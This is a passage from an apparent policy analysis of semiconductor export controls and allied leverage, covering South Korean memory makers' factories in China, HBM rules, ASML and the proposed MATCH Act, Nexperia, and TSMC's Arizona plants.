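The trade data in the study end in May 2021, when Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea were still far below their earlier level. Global Trade Alert's *Japan*, an entry in a database of trade measures, dates Tokyo's revocation of the controls to March 2023. By then South Korean and Japanese companies had been paying for capacity outside Japan for several years. Tokyo can restore the old licensing terms in a day, but a buyer that has found a local supplier has less reason to go back to importing from Japan.

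South Korea's exports of chipmaking machines to China also rose, to about eight times what Makioka and Zhang's comparison implied. They suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix responded by moving some production to their Chinese factories, where they could obtain the restricted chemicals. China's own push to build a chip industry may explain part of the rise. If the suggestion is right, the companies became less dependent on Japanese licences but more exposed to the United States, because they put more equipment in a country where they would soon need American licences.

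### A standing permission for factories in China

Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi, according to VietnamPlus' *Mỹ thúc đẩy siết xuất khẩu chip sang Trung Quốc*. NAND keeps its data when the power is off and stores files in phones and data centres. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips. Industry estimates from 2022 and 2023 suggest that Xi'an made roughly 40% of Samsung's NAND, Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM, and Dalian perhaps a fifth to a third of SK Hynix's NAND. These estimates are old and indicate only the rough scale.

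All three sites use American tools. In October 2022 BIS began restricting equipment for advanced chip production in China, and the rules applied to both Chinese and foreign-owned factories there. The United States softened the effect on the South Korean companies through its validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies approves a company, a list of its sites and the types of goods it may receive. Suppliers can then ship those goods without applying for a licence each time.

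In 2023 the Biden administration widened the permission to cover most American goods, software and technology for making chips at the approved sites. The Trump administration withdrew it. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which BIS published on 2 September 2025, revoked the authorizations of Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), with effect from 31 December. The Intel name was out of date because SK Hynix had completed its purchase of the Dalian factory earlier that year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

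The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, which would take 495 hours of paperwork at its standard estimate of 29.7 minutes each. The larger burden on the companies is that officials can now refuse their applications. In the press release announcing the decision, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

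BIS defended the decision as fair, since no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. In an Asia Times opinion article, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it wants. These points can both be true, because the revocation put South Korean companies in the same legal position as American ones, but the South Korean companies had much more production in China to lose.

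On 30 December 2025, a day before the old status ended, two people familiar with the decision told Reuters that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026. The version in Hong Kong's The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, described this as temporary relief. The new licences also limit quantities, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). SK Hynix received permission for some equipment in 2026, but in early November it was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

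### Why a finished factory is costly to leave

A chip factory costs billions of dollars and has little value for any other purpose. Its owner can't move the building to its home country, and used tools sell for far less than new ones. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects exit cost.

Suppose a company is considering building a $10 billion memory factory. It expects the factory to earn $2 billion a year for ten years after the cost of regular upgrades, or $20 billion in total, ignoring interest. If a government refuses the necessary permits before construction starts, the company loses an expected gain of $10 billion. If the company loses the permits after building the factory, it loses $20 billion in future earnings. Selling the site for $1 billion would reduce its exit cost to $19 billion, almost twice the loss before construction.

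Spending the $10 billion raised the company's exit cost because it turned money the company could have used anywhere into an asset that earns a return in only one place. The exit cost doesn't include the $10 billion itself, which is gone whether the company stays or leaves. Under the compliance condition that Clayton and colleagues use, a government that controls the permits can demand more after construction than before, because the company would then lose more by leaving.

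A licence that covers only maintenance has a slower effect. Memory makers regularly move to new generations that store more data on each wafer, so a factory that can't upgrade becomes less competitive every year. If its annual profit falls by a quarter each year, the factory in the example earns about $7.5 billion over the decade instead of $20 billion. The company still earns more by running the factory than by selling it for $1 billion, so it has about $6.5 billion to lose if the government refuses the next renewal.

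That leverage shrinks with time. After five years without upgrades, the factory has only about $1.4 billion left to earn, little more than its resale value, so a threat to close it puts much less pressure on its owner. An upgrade ban therefore reduces the bargaining power that annual licences create. Washington may accept that loss if its main aim is to stop chip production in China from advancing.

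Samsung and SK Hynix are meanwhile raising equipment spending through 2027 to upgrade existing lines at their Chinese NAND factories, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. This may keep the factories competitive for longer, but it also increases what the companies would lose in a cut-off. The spending is in tension with the American policy against upgrades, though whether replacing a worn-out tool with a newer model counts as maintenance or improvement can depend on who decides.

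The Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that both companies have also tested Chinese tools in case the United States tightens its rules on exports and repairs. The Chinese tools reportedly sell for 20–30% less than Western equivalents. Each tool that works well enough to replace an American one lowers the exit cost that Washington can exploit. It also gives a Chinese toolmaker a demanding customer to learn from, which American policy aims to prevent.

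### An empty cleanroom and a factory in New York

In 2026, SK Hynix and the US Commerce Department negotiated over the line between running a factory and expanding it. SK Hynix had built a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, at its second Dalian factory in 2023 and left it empty. The company wanted to fill the hall with American tools and argued that this was not an expansion because the room already existed. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary, maintained that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade factories or add capacity, though the department never formally refused the licence.

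SK Hynix could offer US investment in return. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, for which Dalian is a key production site, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. The company argued that higher output in Dalian would help pay for them. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to the Reuters account in The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. At an early meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed excited about the investment. The two sides then worked together on several drafts of the licence applications.

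SK Hynix needed approval from both the US Commerce Department and the Treasury before it could buy the tools to fill a room it had built in China three years earlier. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reported that the Treasury had to waive restrictions on investment in China, and that its officials said they would wait for Commerce.

On 4 December 2026 New York officials announced that Solidigm had dropped the project. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the additional licences still had not come through (*SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*, The Straits Times). Solidigm gave up its option to lease the land and said it was looking at sites around the world.

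The company had already built its Dalian factory and could not easily leave, but in New York it had committed little more than an option on land. It could abandon the New York project cheaply, so it could use the threat of withdrawing as a bargaining tool. The threat was credible, since Solidigm carried it out, but the licences had still not been granted by 4 December.

The outcome is an imperfect test of the company's leverage because lower demand would have given it less reason to build in New York even if it had received permission to expand in Dalian. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. A federal tax credit for the New York factories was also due to expire at the end of the year, and SK Hynix had suspended a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange.

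China tried to benefit from the quarrel. Lee reports that the state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and complained that South Korea was bearing much of the cost. But the companies have mixed interests in American controls. Members of Congress were trying to attach the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. The Korean journalist 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, explained that the bill could burden Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories, depending largely on how an exemption is worded. It could also help both companies by slowing two Chinese rivals, the DRAM maker CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC.

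### What high-bandwidth memory gives South Korea

South Korea's position is much stronger in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the American companies that design and rent out AI chips cannot do without. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron control 97% of the wafers used to make HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Akimitsu's market figures imply that the two South Korean companies hold a little under 80% of the market. Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, uses HBM, and chips with older generations of it are inferior however fast their processors are, according to AI Frontiers.

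If South Korea withheld a 78% share, buyers' costs would rise to about four and a half times their original level under the price formula with $s = 2$. The real rise would probably be larger, because Micron could replace only a small part of the missing supply without new production lines, which take years to build.

The United States brought this memory under its own export rules in December 2024. The rule by BIS defines it by how much data it can move for its size:

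$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth in gigabytes per second}}{\text{area in square millimetres}}$$

BIS controls any HBM stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. A stack that moves 300 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 3. If a manufacturer split it into two stacks of half the size and speed, each would move 150 gigabytes per second, below a limit of, say, 200, but would still have a density of 3.

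The rule applies to South Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. A stack that SK Hynix makes in South Korea with American technology needs a US licence if it is going to China, Macau or another destination under a US arms embargo, or to a company with its headquarters in one of them. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications to supply Chinese companies and approve those to supply companies from elsewhere that operate in China. The rule exempts exporters in a list of allied countries from its equipment provisions, but not from its memory provisions.

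A narrower exception for packaging lets companies from the US and a group of partner countries, including South Korea, send less powerful memory to packaging sites without a licence, even in China, if an American or allied company owns and runs the site. The exporter must track what it sends and what comes back. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* limits this to a density below 3.3, so the stack in the example would qualify. Once a packager has joined the memory to a processor, the controls on AI chips apply instead.

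These controls let Washington stop South Korean companies from selling to China, but they don't oblige those companies to sell to American buyers, so South Korea can still withhold supply. The controls do weaken its position by making its producers more dependent on American customers and their partners. China's own AI chips rely on imported memory, so without the controls Chinese companies would be bidding against Nvidia for the same memory stacks.

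The South Korean government has shown little public sign of using this position in bargaining. According to reports of the Dalian talks, company executives did the negotiating and offered an investment in New York, without threatening to withhold memory. The Straits Times mentions South Korean authorities only for raising concerns that a US listing of Solidigm might harm shareholders. Those concerns were about one of the company's ways of paying for the American factories, not about the US permits.

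A South Korean threat to withhold the memory would be hard to believe. The memory is among the two companies' most profitable products, so stopping sales would hurt South Korea badly, and it would not meet Fishman's third condition for a usable chokepoint. Washington could also retaliate quickly by refusing the 2027 licences for the factories in China or restricting American tools and spare parts for the factories in South Korea, where the memory is made. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence and belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

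Seoul has a further reason to be careful, since American controls help preserve its lead. CXMT is still trying to catch up in high-bandwidth memory. It was producing only the second generation when AI Frontiers described the industry, and it needs advanced tools to go further. If South Korea pushed the United States into a broader dispute over export controls, it could gain freer access for its factories in China but also face a stronger Chinese competitor.

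## Dutch lithography machines and US pressure over sales to China

Since 2019 the Dutch government has repeatedly tightened limits on ASML's sales to China under American pressure, even though ASML has no rival in EUV machines. That would seem to put the Netherlands in a stronger position than South Korea, whose companies share the market for high-bandwidth memory with an American rival. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would let Washington impose further limits if the Dutch refused to adopt them.

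### A monopoly that needs foreign parts

An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second. The hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors direct onto the wafer. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies. The part where the laser hits the tin, called the source, comes from a San Diego factory that ASML acquired when it bought the American company Cymer in 2013. A finished machine can cost up to $400 million, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

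ASML owns Cymer, so it decides what Cymer's San Diego factory makes and at what price, but the factory is still under American jurisdiction. BIS could require a licence for every light source shipped from there to the Netherlands. ASML can't build an EUV machine without one, so its monopoly depends on a part that the US government can withhold.

Older DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion machines, sharpen the pattern with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes most of these too, though Nikon of Japan also sells them. A chipmaker can expose the same layer several times on an immersion machine to print features much finer than a single exposure allows, but this takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

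Buyers rely on ASML's engineers, spare parts and software updates to avoid stoppages and to get more out of machines they already own (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). A government that can stop this servicing therefore has some control over machines that ASML delivered years ago.

### From one blocked machine to a shared list

ASML's Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapsed in 2019, and the government did not renew it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) attributes the decision to heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy, and spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026.

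The United States barred its own toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022. That left Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell similar equipment, so the Biden administration negotiated with both governments. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including tools for lithography and for cleaning, etching and coating wafers. The Japanese rules don't name China, but they kept simpler licensing for friendly destinations, which don't include China. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i.

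Washington wanted broader controls, so in October 2023 BIS extended its own licensing requirements to two slightly older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. For almost a year, ASML needed US permission to make these sales of Dutch machines. In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own control list, and ASML applied to The Hague instead. The change made little difference to what ASML could sell, but it returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government, which had adopted the control Washington wanted.

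The December 2024 rule applied the same principle to a much wider range of equipment. It exempts exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from US licensing. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among them, although all five make chipmaking equipment or parts for it.

None of these steps closed the gap in servicing rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

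### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to accept including the act in the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

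Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland's article appeared on 4 December, but the people she spoke to described the changes as minimal, so the April texts are still a useful guide. They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the committee amended before approving it, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Reports of the later text differ on the deadline for allies, with Digi24, relaying Politico, giving 150 days and a December article in the Hindustan Times giving eight months.

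| Provision | House text, April | Senate text, April | Reports of later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 240 days | 150 days | 150 days (Digi24) or eight months (Hindustan Times) |
| Single extension | up to 60 days | up to 90 days | – |
| Servicing at listed Chinese plants | US licence | US licence, with a policy of refusal | US permission, no outright ban (Eastland) |
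| Trigger for US restrictions | no certificate that all allies have complied | certificate that diplomacy with an ally has failed and delay would harm national security | US restrictions after a period of negotiation (Eastland) |
| Expiry | after five years | none | – |

**Machines.** Both texts would stop sales of certain equipment to almost any buyer in China. They mainly cover equipment for which no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes enough of a comparable product. In the Senate text, "enough" means 75% of the demand from such countries, and "comparable" means that a chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Suppose Chinese factories need 100 etching machines of one type a year. This test would cover that type only if Chinese companies can make fewer than 75 comparable machines.

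The Senate test is based on Chinese production on the day the law takes effect, so later progress by a Chinese toolmaker would not free its foreign rivals to compete. The House text sets no such date and requires a new review every year. Both texts also list some machines that officials must include. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the House dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, but kept the one on immersion DUV machines. The Dutch already control ASML's best immersion models, so the main change for ASML would be controls on the older ones.

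A second set of controls covers particular factories and applies to almost anything subject to American law, including spare parts. The House text covers advanced chip factories in China and the plants of the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The Senate text adds Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Both texts also cover Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to the foreign lenses, lasers and other components they need to build competing machines.

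Both texts exempt a factory from the countrywide controls if it already exists when the law takes effect and a company from outside China still owns and runs it. That should protect the main Samsung and SK Hynix sites. Neither text specifies whether the exemption extends to new equipment for a building that stood empty on that date, the question SK Hynix faced in Dalian. Separately, the Senate text restricts the plants of any company with a joint development or research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, this could apply to Samsung or SK Hynix if their trials of Chinese tools involved such an agreement.

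Both texts use the same very broad definition of servicing, which includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on adjusting a process. According to Eastland, the latest version requires US permission for this work instead of banning it outright. How much that helps ASML depends on how officials treat the applications. The House text of April already required only a licence, but it also required officials to certify that they were judging servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of refusal. If the final text keeps that standard, ASML will seldom get a licence.

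The House text gives allies 240 days to match the American controls, or up to 300 with an extension. The Senate text allows at most 240 days, including its extension. In both texts, officials may extend the deadline only if the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching the controls, so the Dutch government couldn't use the extra time to keep arguing about whether to adopt them.

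The House and Senate texts differ most in what happens if an ally does nothing. The House text requires the Commerce Department to impose restrictions unless officials certify that every allied supplier has complied. The Senate text allows restrictions only after officials find that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would "materially undermine" national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could decline to make that finding.

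The House wording would also make allies depend on each other's decisions. It counts countries that make key components as supplier countries, so Germany would probably be included because of Zeiss and Trumpf. If one country refused, the certificate would be blocked for all of them, and the resulting licence requirement for servicing could also apply to companies from countries that had agreed. Even if Japan adopted every control, its toolmakers might still need American permission to repair their machines in China because the Netherlands had not.

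The United States would continue to supervise allies that complied. Both texts let the US government lift its restrictions once an ally has matched them, but require it to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. Under the House text, this can include the way the ally handles licence applications, so American officials would in effect review how Dutch officials decide individual cases.

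### Whether tighter controls would slow China

The sponsors argue that gaps in allied controls defeat American ones. If Applied Materials may not supply or service an advanced Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron may, the American company loses the business and the factory keeps running. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership* quotes John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, as promising a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, says that Washington would act alone if allies missed the deadline. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also presents it as a way to close the gap between allied and American controls.

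The case is strongest for DUV machines. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

At half the yield, SMIC must process twice as many wafers per working chip. If the repeated exposures also double the time each wafer spends in lithography, the same number of working chips takes four times as much machine time. The number of machines therefore limits SMIC's output far more than it would TSMC's, so each additional machine ASML sells to SMIC matters more.

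Dutch ministers object first to the United States claiming the right to decide on ASML's exports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government considers the reach of the US bill, the MATCH Act, unacceptable between partners. The government's formal rejection cited economic reasons as well as sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies should discuss and agree export controls rather than have them imposed.

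These objections have a practical basis. The Netherlands negotiated its 2023 and 2024 export controls and can adjust them if circumstances change. Under the MATCH Act, it could not loosen them without triggering American restrictions.

The second objection is lost revenue. China provided 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang. Press figures differ partly because some count only machines and others include servicing. The Hindustan Times, for example, reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, but its 19% figure for the first nine months of 2026 is China's share of total revenue. China's share can fall even if sales to China do not, because customers elsewhere may buy more.

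Estimates of the damage also vary. IO+ puts ASML's Chinese servicing revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and estimates that up to $9 billion of its total Chinese sales are at risk. On those figures, the December concession on servicing would protect at most about a sixth of the business, even if Washington granted every licence. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, equal to 10% of ASML's projected revenue for 2028. That is about half of China's current share of revenue, which suggests the bank expects some Chinese sales to continue or other customers to buy some of the machines.

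ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made the third objection in October, saying that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

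The Bernstein figures cover every kind of tool, and the rise came during a period of growing export controls and heavy Chinese government support. They show that substitution is under way, but not how much the MATCH Act would add to it. Lithography machines are also the hardest tools to replace. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that any factory was using the immersion machine made by SMEE, China's main lithography company, for production.

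Moolenaar accepts that China wants to replace ASML but draws the opposite conclusion to Dassen's. He thinks Beijing will use the machines it buys to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market, whatever the Netherlands does. If he is right, continued sales earn ASML a few more years of income and give its future competitors something to study. If Dassen is right, the income also pays for research that keeps ASML ahead, and Chinese chipmakers that can still buy its machines have less reason to settle for worse local ones. Who is right depends on how many years a ban would delay China's progress in lithography, and nobody has a good estimate.

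The harm would extend beyond AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and factories there could not expand production without new DUV machines.

### What each side would lose

A Dutch refusal to comply would not necessarily save ASML's Chinese sales, because the US restrictions that followed would cover the same machines. Let $L$ be the profit that ASML would lose under the new controls, whichever government imposed them. Let $c$ be the extra cost if Washington imposed them itself, for instance because Dutch companies lost their exemption for other equipment. If $p$ is the probability that Washington never acts, the Netherlands loses less by refusing when

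$$(1-p)(L+c) < L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L+c}$$

If $L$ is 6 and $c$ is 1, refusing is the better choice when the chance that Washington will back down is above about 14%. If $c$ rises to 6, the chance must be above 50%. The calculation leaves out the value the Dutch place on deciding for themselves, and it assumes that ASML would obey American rules, as it has so far. But it shows why the wording of the trigger matters. An automatic restriction makes $p$ small, while one that depends on a finding by the administration gives allies more reason to hold out.

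European officials had reason to think the administration might be lenient. When they complained, the White House told them that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to Digi24, and some in the industry hoped President Trump would enforce it loosely. Ricketts, the bill's main Senate sponsor, refused to soften it for Europe's benefit.

IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished in one country for obeying another's law. Beijing could also restrict exports of critical raw materials. The Dutch government may prefer to leave the order to Washington if that makes it a less obvious target for retaliation.

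A complete break between the Netherlands and the United States would be far more damaging and would hurt both countries. Intel, Micron and TSMC could not equip new advanced factories without ASML. Machines already in use would keep running for a while, then fail one by one as they needed parts or engineers that only ASML has.

ASML would be in trouble at least as quickly. If light sources stopped arriving from San Diego, ASML could finish EUV machines only until its stock ran out. It could not rely on its home market either, because it sells almost nothing in Europe. The Netherlands would lose much more than the United States relative to the size of its economy, but the United States would lose the supply of new AI chips on which its largest technology companies depend.

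Neither government can easily threaten a complete break, because both would suffer badly. The United States has the advantage in smaller disputes because it can restrict one type of machine or withdraw one exemption with little immediate harm to American chipmakers. The Dutch government has few comparable options. If it delayed machines or servicing for American customers, it would hurt ASML's own sales and give those customers a reason to support harsher treatment of the company.

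On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would not say whether the cabinet was prepared to use ASML's position as leverage, but said the Netherlands had to be ready for anything. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that his cabinet had written to the US Congress, following an earlier letter from the Dutch parliament. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, thinks Europe has made too little use of the company's position.

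Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Sjoerdsma rejected the concession on servicing the same day. He still wanted to stop the bill and, if it passed, would look for ways to resist its application. The EU's Blocking Statute is one possible tool for that.

### Nexperia and the Affiliates Rule

A year earlier, another American rule had contributed to a crisis at Nexperia, a much less advanced Dutch company based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which sell for a few cents and go into cars. In December 2024, BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List, a register of restricted foreign companies. The listing did not at first cover Nexperia, because BIS treated subsidiaries as separate companies.

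The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, changed that. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that it automatically applies the same restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed party and 25% by another is covered. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so suppliers would need licences to send Nexperia American goods and technology, even though its headquarters and wafer factories were in Europe.

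On the same day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that had never been used before. His order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management but left Wingtech as the owner. Karremans cited serious governance failures and a risk that Europe would lose the company's technology and production. In early October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and gave a custodian control of nearly all the shares.

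Karremans denied that the United States had pressed him to act and called the timing a coincidence. But according to court documents, American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption. The denial may still be accurate, because the threat of restrictions on a Dutch employer gave the government a reason to intervene even if nobody in Washington asked it to.

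China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its output to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The Dutch state had gained a say over the head office, but the finished chips were in a factory under Chinese jurisdiction. Carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. In principle, it is not hard to find a new supplier of such simple parts, but a carmaker has to test each replacement before using it.

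Supply resumed through a deal between Washington and Beijing. After Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China began exempting Nexperia's civilian chips from the export stop, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The company remained divided because its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant in late October, in a dispute over who controlled it.

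In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. The rule that had put the company at risk was still on hold ten months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the trade truce, under which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports in return. If the truce ends and BIS takes no further action, the rule will take effect again, and whether it applies to Nexperia will depend on the company's ownership, not its management.

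## Taiwan's chip factories and the American effort to move production

TSMC uses Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory to make and package most of the world's AI processors in Taiwan. If those factories stopped, most of the supply of new AI chips would stop too, and replacing the factories would take years. TSMC has been building factories in Arizona since the start of the decade, encouraged first by American subsidies and then by the threat of tariffs. Taiwan's government has accepted this up to a point. It relies on the United States for weapons and political support, and many Taiwanese believe that American dependence on their factories helps maintain that support.

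### How much still depends on one island

Taiwanese companies earn 60% of the world's foundry revenue and make over 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that about 90% of advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan. The council's chip figure covers Taiwanese companies' factories anywhere in the world, so only that figure should include TSMC's Arizona output. Neither publication explains its method, and both estimates are close enough to the 92% in Akimitsu's older source that they may be based on it. They are probably still about right, because TSMC had only one American factory making advanced chips by December 2026.

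Packaging is just as concentrated. TSMC has about 90% of the market, according to Akimitsu's figures. UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* describes the packaging plant TSMC plans in Arizona as its first advanced one outside Taiwan, so until that plant opens, the company will do all of its advanced packaging on the island.

The Arizona project is the best evidence of how long it takes to replace Taiwanese chip plants. TSMC announced its first plant there in 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. This took more than four years even though TSMC is the most experienced company in the business and won up to $6.6 billion in federal grants. TSMC has blamed some of its difficulties on shortages of skilled workers, problems maintaining equipment, and American labour laws.

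| Arizona site | Position in late 2026 | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| First chip plant | making 4-nanometre chips | late 2024 (achieved) |
| Second chip plant | building complete, machines going in | third quarter of 2027 |
| Third chip plant | machines due from September 2027 | – |
| Fourth chip plant | early construction | – |
| Fifth phase | groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | – |
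| Amkor packaging plant | building due by mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | under construction | before 2029 |

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected machines to start arriving at the second plant in the last quarter of 2026, and The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for mass production. TSMC therefore needs most of a year after a building is finished to install the machines, tune them and get its customers to approve the chips. If the third plant takes as long, it will start in the second half of 2028.

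### A chip made in Phoenix

TSMC's first plant in Arizona now prints the circuits for Nvidia processors. The share of its chips that work is similar to that in Taiwan, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang told Reuters in April 2026. But the Korean journalist 정, writing about the same interview in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*, reported that much of what the plant makes for Nvidia and Apple still goes to Taiwan for packaging.

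TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Engineers place the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon, which carries the wiring between them. They then mount this assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. After testing, the part goes into a server, often built by a Taiwanese contractor such as Foxconn.

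Whichever of these steps has the least capacity limits the number of finished chips. Suppose Arizona makes enough processors for 100,000 AI chips a month, but packagers outside Taiwan can handle only 10,000. If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, American buyers would get 10,000 chips a month, and the remaining processors would pile up unfinished. Doubling the Arizona plant's output would not give buyers any more finished chips.

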